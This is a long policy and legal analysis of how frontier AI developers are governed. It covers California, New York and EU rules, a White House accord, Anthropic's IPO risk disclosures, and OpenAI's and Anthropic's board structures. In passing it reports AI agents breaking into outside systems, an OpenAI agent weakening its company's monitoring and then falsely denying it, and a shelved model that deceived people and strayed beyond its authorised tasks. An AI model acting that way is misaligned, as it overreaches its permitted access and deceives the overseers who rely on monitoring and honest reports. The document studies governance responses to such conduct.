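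The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the harm must arise from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

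A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces these risks. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model. According to the official digest that CalMatters reproduces, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. This last duty matters because many of the worst incidents of 2026 happened inside the companies, before customers had the models.

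Brookings says the result turns a patchwork of self-regulation into legal duties. A company could once quietly drop a test it had promised to run before release, but now the state's attorney general can take it to court for doing so. The system's weakness is that each company writes its own framework and can comply by promising less, as long as it publishes any important change and gives its reasons.

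The Act leaves most decisions about internal governance to the company, but it requires large developers to give staff who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report dangers. Developers must share these reports and their responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, though they do not have to share a report with a director accused of wrongdoing in it. This gives safety staff a route to the board that doesn't depend on the chief executive, and directors who have received their reports will find it hard to claim that nobody warned them.

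The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 was tougher than the final law. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

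The amended Act closely follows California's and no longer bans unreasonably risky releases. According to the law firm Davis Polk, developers must file disclosures with the state, publish detailed risk management documents and report safety incidents, and the most significant duties again fall on large developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

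The amended Act could still affect boards more than California's does, because it gives broad powers to make and enforce rules to New York's Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers. The department's cybersecurity rules require the boards of those companies to oversee their defences, and require the most senior executive to certify each year that the company complied or admit that it did not. If the department wrote similar rules for AI developers, a chief executive would have to sign a statement about safety controls that might later turn out to be false.

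### The European Union

In *From Code to Compliance* (2025), Soder and Prović describe two tiers of obligation under the EU's AI Act. Every provider of a general-purpose model has basic duties, and providers of models with "systemic risk" also have safety duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

The definition of systemic risk covers large effects on the EU market and foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if the harm can spread widely. It does not specify a number of deaths. In a press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the European Commission gave as examples making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and losing control of the model.

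According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers in the higher tier must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to do this. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

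That chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to consider four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the developer must decide in advance how much risk it would accept, leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. This is the closest any of these rules comes to a legal limit on risk. The developer sets the limit itself, but it must justify its decision in a report to the EU's AI Office, which can challenge the reasoning.

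The chapter is also much more specific than the American statutes about who is responsible. It uses the European term "management body", which includes both the directors who supervise a company and the executives who run it. A signatory can meet the requirement by dividing the work as follows:

- a committee of the supervising directors, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body oversees how the company manages systemic risk
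- the executives in charge of research and products manage the risks that their own work creates
- another executive, with no responsibility for that work, supports and monitors them
- an internal or external auditor tells the overseers whether the arrangements are adequate.

The company must also give these people enough money, staff, computing power and information to do the job. Separating the monitor from the product team matters because an executive whose bonus depends on a launch has a reason to play down a bad test result. Other arrangements may satisfy the chapter, but a board that only heard an annual presentation from the head of research would struggle to demonstrate oversight.

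The three sets of rules differ most in how quickly a developer must report trouble and how much it could have to pay.

| Rule | First report of an incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York | 72 hours | $1 million per violation |
| EU Act and safety chapter | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

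For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the American figure for a single violation. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, which might cost much more than the fine. Directors have a duty not to break the law for profit, so a board may not treat California's penalties as a minor expense, even though they are small by comparison.

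California's reporting rules probably would not have covered most of the intrusions of 2026. They apply to "critical safety incidents", which generally involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The main exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Claude Mythos 5 broke into a security company's database, but it injured nobody, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The OpenAI agent that weakened the company's monitoring and then falsely denied it comes closer to meeting the exception.

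The European chapter is stricter about cyberattacks and requires signatories to make a first report within five days of learning of a serious breach. OpenAI told the Australian government about its agent's Medicare intrusion at least ten days after discovering it.

### The White House accord

President Trump has preferred to rely on promises. On 29 September 2026 he published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document signed by leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is the president's name for AI.

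Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, including whether they break into systems they were not meant to enter. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent board committee should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes any problems.

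The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what they agreed:

| By | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
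| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to have independent directors meet as a committee to check compliance |

The promise about the board is the weakest. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet, whereas they "committed" to the minimum standards. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and still have no findings a year later. Hiring an auditor also doesn't settle what it may examine or publish. Anthropic, for example, could have vetoed publication of METR's review.

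Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so missing one of its deadlines does not in itself break the law. If a board withdrew from the accord, the business judgment rule would probably protect its decision.

But a voluntary promise can have legal consequences. If a company announced that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had, it could face claims that it had deceived customers or investors. SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Falsely claiming to have met the accord's standards might break this rule, even though failing to meet them would not.

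The audit reports could matter even more, because directors breach their duty of oversight if they consciously ignore warnings, and a committee set up under the accord will receive such warnings in writing. If an auditor found that an AI system could switch off its own monitoring, the directors would have to respond in good faith. A cynical board therefore has some reason to prefer a narrow audit, but a board that deliberately avoided learning about such a danger would also risk a claim. No final Delaware decision has yet applied the duty of oversight to failures of AI governance, according to *Operational AI Washing*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Akerman. A judge in the first case might well ask why a company lacked controls that its main competitors had all promised to adopt.

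WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments are consistent with what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. This is good advice for limiting liability, but a company could follow it by promising less. The public benefits more if the company keeps the commitment and changes its conduct to match.

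### What a company must tell investors

A company that sells shares to the American public must describe the main risks of buying them. In a filing published in October 2026, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes similar wording about "existential risk to humanity". This was blunter than the website The State of AI had expected, as it had predicted that the company's lawyers would describe the danger in more familiar language. Journalists had also tried drafting the warning themselves in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

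Other companies' filings give some idea of how unusual this was. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares the length of the risk sections in several technology companies' filings when they first sold shares. Anthropic's has 69,800 words, about four and a half times as many as Meta's 15,600. However, length is a poor measure of danger. Meta went public in 2012, long before it trained frontier models, and Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words although it had no risk of human extinction to explain. Alphabet is a better comparison because it already owned Google DeepMind when it wrote its annual report for 2024. In that report, it presented AI mainly as a source of ethical, legal and technical problems that could damage its brands and cost it money, even though Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had signed the extinction statement in 2023.

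This difference doesn't prove that either company broke the rules, which require companies to disclose "material" risks. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an uncertain event, American courts weigh how likely it is against how large its effect would be, so even an unlikely disaster can be material. A 1% chance of destroying a company worth $1 trillion is an expected loss of $10 billion. But Alphabet also sells advertising and cloud computing, and it could argue that a reasonable investor would learn little from a warning about extinction.

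When a company first sells shares to the public, the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact that the law required. Buyers do not have to prove intent to deceive. Most of the directors must sign the document, and all of them can be personally liable unless they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe it was accurate. If investors paid $100 a share and the price had fallen to $60 when they sued, they could claim up to $40 a share, less any part of the fall that the defendants proved had another cause. Congress has protected some forecasts by companies that are already listed, but not those made in initial public offerings.

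The easiest disclosure mistake to prove is describing something that has already happened as a possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed Facebook's shareholders to sue over a warning that outsiders might misuse users' data, because the company allegedly knew that Cambridge Analytica had already misused it. An AI developer whose agents had broken into other companies' systems would face the same problem if it told investors only that this "could" happen.

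The State of AI argued that if Anthropic had played down the danger in its prospectus, one of its own senior researchers would have been on record contradicting it, because Evan Hubinger had publicly estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone. No rule obliges a company to print an employee's estimate, and managers may honestly disagree with it. But if they tell investors that the risk is low, they can mislead them by leaving out important facts that undermine that opinion, such as an outside reviewer's doubts about the company's tests.

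Saying too much is much less dangerous legally than saying too little, since a buyer can hardly complain of too many warnings. But victims of a smaller disaster could use a warning about existential risk in a negligence case, as evidence that the company foresaw the danger. Companies can also exaggerate how powerful their technology is, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has punished firms for false claims about AI. An important warning may also get lost among the others. Anthropic's risk section would take more than four and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. Companies whose risk section runs beyond 15 pages must provide a summary of no more than two pages.

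Disclosure seems unlikely to reduce the risk of extinction by affecting the share price. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes how hard it is for investors to weigh the promise of the company's technology against its danger. This is hard partly because extinction would make every investment worthless. An investor who sold Anthropic's shares and bought a supermarket's would still lose everything, so fear of extinction gives investors no financial reason to pay less for Anthropic in particular. But investors can avoid losses from a disaster that hurts one developer and spares the rest of the market, which gives boards a reason to prevent such disasters.

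### Do rules for smaller disasters reduce the largest one?

The American thresholds are tiny compared with the outcomes that forecasters and philosophers discuss.

| Threshold | Deaths | Multiple of California's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 50 | 1 |
| MIT-led Delphi study | 1 million | 20,000 |
| 2022 forecasting tournament | 800 million | 16 million |
| Extinction | 8 billion | 160 million |

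A company could therefore accept that its models pose a catastrophic risk under California law while believing that they could never threaten humanity. The law does not require it to take a position on extinction, which is probably one reason such laws could pass, since a legislator who dismisses the risk of extinction may still worry about a cyberattack on a hospital network.

These rules may also reduce the largest risk, because large and small disasters could begin in the same way. A model that can help someone make a weapon that kills 100 people may be close to being able to help with one that kills millions. Protecting models better against theft and testing whether they can evade control make both kinds of disaster less likely. Incident reports would also give governments a record of early failures to learn from, which they have lacked so far.

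Those who expect a "treacherous turn" have good reason to doubt this, because the system would cause no reportable incidents beforehand, and a clean record might make its developer more confident. The rules could also direct safety teams towards familiar harms and paperwork. The American statutes let a developer release a model it considers extremely dangerous, provided it has followed its framework and told the truth about the risk, and a $1 million fine will not deter a company that expects to earn billions.

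How much the rules help therefore depends on how often smaller incidents would precede a disaster. Suppose the rules halve the risk from routes to extinction that would first produce such incidents. The total risk of extinction then falls by 30% if those routes account for 60% of it, but by only 5% if they account for 10%. Nobody knows the true share. The events of 2026 are some evidence that misaligned systems cause visible trouble before they are capable of catastrophe, but later systems may be better at avoiding detection.

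The rules are least suited to a gradual loss of human influence. California's definition of catastrophic risk would exclude it, because it would involve no single incident and might kill nobody. The EU's reference to harm to society as a whole could cover it, but such a loss is not one of the four risks that the safety chapter singles out, so a developer would have to identify it on its own.

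## Charters and trusts that bind AI companies to humanity's interests, and how they have worked

OpenAI and Anthropic have written humanity's interests into their governing documents, and so have accepted duties that no AI statute imposes. Both now run their businesses through a public benefit corporation, the kind of company Vice Chancellor Laster mentioned when he dismissed McRitchie's claim against Meta. Each also has a second body, a nonprofit at OpenAI and a trust at Anthropic, that chooses most or all of the directors and is meant to protect the mission.

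### What a public benefit corporation changes

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company serve its shareholders, but those of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its charter commits it to building and running advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

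This would make some difference to the board told of a 5% chance of catastrophe. An ordinary board would only have to consider the harm to the company, while a benefit corporation's board would also have to weigh the lives at stake. But the law doesn't specify how much weight to give those lives. Under the Delaware statute, directors satisfy the duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts and one that at least one person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. A judge might use that last condition against directors who knowingly risked the lives of a tenth of humanity, but nobody has tested this.

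Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 therefore made such a suit much easier to bring. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% of the company would cost $30 billion, whereas $2 million buys about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83. The people an AI disaster would hurt still cannot bring such a suit unless they own shares.

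*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025) reports that many scholars doubt these laws can hold directors to account. There has been very little litigation, and courts apply the business judgment rule to how directors balance competing interests. Some scholars also consider the form almost redundant, because an ordinary board may already consider outsiders' interests. The form probably protects directors who choose caution more than it restrains those who don't.

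### OpenAI: a nonprofit in charge of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties to its purposes. Usually only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties.

Donations could not pay for the computing power OpenAI wanted, so it created for-profit subsidiaries, sold stakes in them and gave employees equity. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge. Investors, including Microsoft, agreed to profit caps of up to 100 times their investment, and OpenAI advised them to think of the money "in the spirit of a donation".

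In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, the Attorney General of Delaware, began a review that October and worked with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. OpenAI then changed its plan and kept the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who here are "all of humanity". A public official can therefore enforce OpenAI's mission on the public's behalf, which is not the case for an ordinary company.

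Both states set conditions before they agreed not to object. The California Attorney General (2025) put his into a signed memorandum. The main ones on safety are:

- the nonprofit alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them
- on safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns or any other interest
- the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow
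- the committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, may attend the corporation's board meetings but may not be one of its directors
- California gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the corporation's mission or control.

The second condition is much stricter than the ordinary balancing duty because directors may not consider profit at all. The campaign group Not For Private Gain called it a critical foundational requirement. The condition's effect depends on which decisions count as safety issues. The memorandum counts everything the committee decides, but directors could disagree about whether a plan to double the speed of research is a commercial matter or a safety matter. The mission also includes spreading AI's benefits, so a director could sincerely conclude that a risky release served it.

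The two boards also overlap. The conditions require only two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, to stay off the corporation's board, and OpenAI had a year to arrange that. The other directors can sit on both boards and so supervise themselves. They must take yearly training on their separate duties, some of it from the corporation's chief compliance officer. The nonprofit also owned about a quarter of the corporation after the restructuring, so a decision that hurt the business would shrink the nonprofit's funds. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

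The committee's clearest power is over releases, but many of the incidents of 2026 happened during internal training and testing. California's memorandum also promises the committee an effective right of approval over safety matters in model development. The scope of that right depends on a contract between the nonprofit and the corporation.

### Anthropic: a trust that elects directors

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, which at first let them elect one of the company's five directors, then two, then three. *Amoral Drift* expected the Trust to gain a majority by 2025. The directors it had appointed became a majority only in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of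 the drug company Novartis, was joining the board.

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. One of the five seats was vacant when the company published its final prospectus, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

The Trust kept its board majority after the flotation, but the founders gained much more power over everything else. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share, held by a company the seven co-founders own. The share has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many shares the public buys. The general vote elects three of the seven directors, and the Trust elects the other four. Amazon and Google, which held 14.6% and 13.4% of the company after the flotation, own shares that carry no general vote.

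| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The nonprofit chooses all of them | The Trust elects four; a general vote that the founders control elects three |
| What directors weigh on safety | The mission only | Shareholders' returns, the people affected and the public benefit |
| Who can halt a release, apart from managers and the main board | The nonprofit's safety committee | Nobody, though the Trust can replace its four directors |
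| Who can enforce the duty to the mission | The attorneys general of Delaware and California | Shareholders with a large enough holding |

Anthropic's trustees could not themselves order the company to stop a release that the founders favoured. The filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Tangermann (2026) therefore appears to be mistaken in writing, in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, that the Trust can delay or stop a model. The trustees would have to persuade their four directors to outvote the other three, or replace them with people who would.

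Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can still overrule the Trust if they act together with the employees, who have a special class of shares for certain limited votes. He expects the Trust to gain real control only once enough founders have left, and thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. Ann Lipton, a law professor whom Tangermann quotes, says that the Trust and the founders hold the power between them, so "you either trust" them to balance society's interests "or you don't".

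It is also unclear who would correct a Trust that did too little. Anthropic's lawyers say the company and large groups of its shareholders can sue the trustees. *Amoral Drift* points out that shareholders might well sue trustees who cost them money, but have little reason to sue those who let a dangerous and profitable project go ahead.

### November 2023: the board that dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had complete authority to do this, and no shareholder could vote the directors out. Large numbers of employees threatened to resign, and Microsoft promised them all jobs. Four days after his dismissal Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

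*Amoral Drift* attributes this to the leverage that employees and Microsoft had over OpenAI. The company had protected its board against shareholders, but it had given equity to its staff and to Microsoft, whose computers it depended on. The article calls such parties "superstakeholders" because they want profits, as shareholders do, and can also cripple the business by leaving. Many employees had been waiting to sell some of their shares, and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. The sale went through in February 2024 and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

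The article admits that this account is partly speculation, and employees may also have thought the board was wrong. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, notes that the details are still in dispute and that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust. The review also found that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. So the events of 2023 did not test whether a board can stop a dangerous model. But a board that tried to stop one would face the same employees and supplier. It would probably need to explain its reasons quickly and in public, which the 2023 board did not do.

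Anthropic faces similar pressure. Zinner reports that five of the seven companies that bought shares privately alongside the flotation already supply it with chips or computing capacity. Their new shares carry no general vote, but their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. The company has about $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, of which $70.7 billion falls due within a year. There is no evidence that any supplier has used its contract to influence safety decisions, but directors who wanted to pause for six months would have to consider how the company would pay its bills.

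### September and October 2026: a shelved model and three dismissals

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. It reportedly deceived people more often and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

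This is good evidence that a leading developer will sometimes accept a commercial loss for safety, even in a race. It is weaker evidence for the nonprofit structure, because an executive gave the public explanation and an ordinary company might also hold back a model that deceives its customers. The loss was also limited, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A harder test would be a model that passed the company's thresholds but still worried the committee.

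On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said that an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

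Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company needs to protect its secrets, some of which would be dangerous if the wrong people got them. But the dismissals could damage safety oversight even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because directors depend on employees to tell them what is going wrong. If other researchers conclude that talking to an evaluator could get them fired, they will tell the safety committee less.

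The two episodes also show that some groups of employees have more influence than others. In 2023 most of the staff wanted the same thing and could threaten to leave together, but three researchers in 2026 had no such leverage.

### Can corporate governance handle a catastrophic risk?

Soon after Altman's return, Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School argued that once AI becomes uncontrollable, it will be too late for a safety-minded board to "pull the plug", Board Agenda reported. He thinks good governance can help for a while, but only governments can regulate a danger of this size.

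He concluded from OpenAI's crisis that a company that takes its social purpose seriously has to limit the power of its executives as well as its investors. In his view, independent directors are not enough, because they may have no particular reason to pursue the mission, so outsiders may need to examine the board's decisions. He also wants directors with "cognitive distance" from the developers, meaning that they see the risks differently. He suggested that the board that dismissed Altman may have had too little of this distance because it included so many AI experts, and that the business people who replaced them might also have too little.

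Tallarita's idea of "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who argued that listed companies tend to shed their social commitments. If a bidder offers a high price for a company and plans to run it less scrupulously, each small shareholder knows that one vote will not decide the outcome, so even those who dislike the plan may sell. Boards anticipate this and become less scrupulous first, to keep the share price up. Anthropic's Class F share removes this takeover threat, because no bidder can win a general vote against the founders. But it does not reduce pressure from staff and suppliers, which *Amoral Drift* considers the greater threat to AI companies.

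Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard criticise both companies for the opposite reason. In an abstract that LexBlog reproduces, they object that "self-appointed mission guardians" can decide how much of the investors' profit to sacrifice. They know of only one earlier case, at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's when Unilever owned it. They think the guardians there harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission.

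One ice cream company is limited evidence, but *Amoral Drift* also cites more encouraging research on businesses that a foundation owns or controls, which are more common in Europe. These businesses tend to be reasonably profitable, and scholars credit them with resisting short-term pressure and keeping to their missions. They seem to work best when the foundation's directors keep some distance from management but still think of themselves as owners. Anthropic's trustees have that distance, but they may never come to think of themselves as owners, because they serve one-year terms and have no stake in the company.

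There is still a reasonable case for these structures. They put some decisions in the hands of people who don't profit from a release, and they let directors turn down money without claiming that caution is always profitable. OpenAI's version also gives two attorneys general a continuing right to ask questions. Tallarita is probably right that none of this can replace regulation, but his image of a board trying to shut down an uncontrollable system leaves out the earlier decisions. A board can act while a model is still in testing, as OpenAI did in September, but it cannot make the same decision for its competitors.

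### Why stopping alone may not help

Suppose two companies, A and B, are developing the same dangerous technology, and each can race or pause for safety work. They split $200 billion in profits equally if both race or both pause, but if only one races, it gets everything. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if anyone races and 2% if both pause. Each result in the table is a company's profit minus its expected loss from a catastrophe, in billions of dollars, with A's result first. An ordinary company counts a catastrophe as a loss of $500 billion, its own value. A company whose charter makes it count some of the harm to other people puts the loss at $5 trillion.

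| Choice | Chance of catastrophe | Two ordinary companies | Two companies that count wider harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 10% | 50, 50 | −400, −400 |
| A races, B pauses | 10% | 150, −50 | −300, −500 |
| A pauses, B races | 10% | −50, 150 | −500, −300 |
| Both pause | 2% | 90, 90 | 0, 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma that Jones described, each ordinary company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 50 instead of the 90 they could have had.

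Wider charters only partly change this. If B pauses, A now prefers to pause as well, because 0 is better than −300. If B races, A still prefers to race, because −400 is better than −500. Pausing alone would cost A its profits and leave the chance of catastrophe at 10%. A charter can therefore make a joint pause stable without giving either company a reason to pause first.

Two published models each reach one of these results. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) finds that when a catastrophe would hit every competitor equally, its size does not affect the decision to race. In the table, A's expected loss is the same whether it races or pauses, as long as B races. Tan therefore expects that even "warning shots", meaning disasters short of extinction, would not slow the race. He also cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable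 if the loss from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. Companies in that model choose before the race starts, while those in Tan's are already racing and expect their rivals to continue.

Tan's conclusion depends on two strong assumptions, that the winner takes nearly everything and that one company's restraint does nothing for safety. If one company's decision to stop cut the chance of catastrophe in the table from 10% to 7%, a company that counted the wider harm would prefer to stop, because stopping would score −350 and continuing −400. Its decision could have that effect if it was well ahead and its rivals mostly copied it, or if it persuaded a government to act. This is less likely when several companies are evenly matched, and Alphabet and Meta have no comparable trust or nonprofit above their boards.

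### What a board can still do

The table suggests that boards should make conditional commitments, such as a promise to pause if named competitors do the same and outsiders can check. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made a similar promise to stop competing with another project that valued safety, and start helping it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The Charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, which makes the promise hard to rely on. A useful commitment would specify the trigger, who decides whether it has occurred, and what the company would then stop doing.

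Anthropic's position is already conditional in a looser sense. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that the company will bring in embedded outside evaluators whether or not its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also reads it as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. These positions are consistent, but they make the company's restraint depend almost entirely on an industry-wide agreement that does not yet exist.

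Boards can therefore support rules that bind everyone. Such rules would also avoid a legal problem, since competitors who privately agree to hold back products may break competition law. Strine (2025), the judge who decided the Blue Bell case, stresses that outside regulation remains important and warns against letting corporations undermine it. Directors can at least find out what their company's lobbyists are asking for and stop them from opposing rules that the company publicly claims to want. Tan recommends making developers liable for unsafe releases and sharing the winner's profits. In the table, if the companies split the $200 billion equally whatever they did, neither would gain by racing.

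An outside audit helps competitors trust each other as well as helping with ordinary oversight, because a company is more likely to pause if it can verify that its rival has paused too. The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to appoint auditors, but a board can go further by letting the auditor choose what to examine and publish the results without the company's permission. The law professor Stavros Gadinis argued before the flotation that Anthropic's mission needs "machinery", according to the summary of his article in Fortune, *Berkeley Law professor* (Gadinis, 2026).

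Pay is harder to get right. *Amoral Drift* considers giving staff more shares if the company meets safety goals, which would reduce their reason to resist a cautious board. But someone has to measure safety, and a board that is itself drifting could set easy targets. Share awards also usually last about three years, and some dangers may take longer to appear. The article suggests that a body like Anthropic's Trust could measure safety.

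California requires an anonymous reporting channel, but directors can also protect dissent in other ways. They could let safety staff speak directly to an independent director, agree in writing what staff may tell an outside evaluator, and have the independent director review any proposal to dismiss someone who has raised a safety concern. Such a review might not have changed what happened to Korbak, Wang and Balesni, but the board would have heard more than the managers' side of the dispute.
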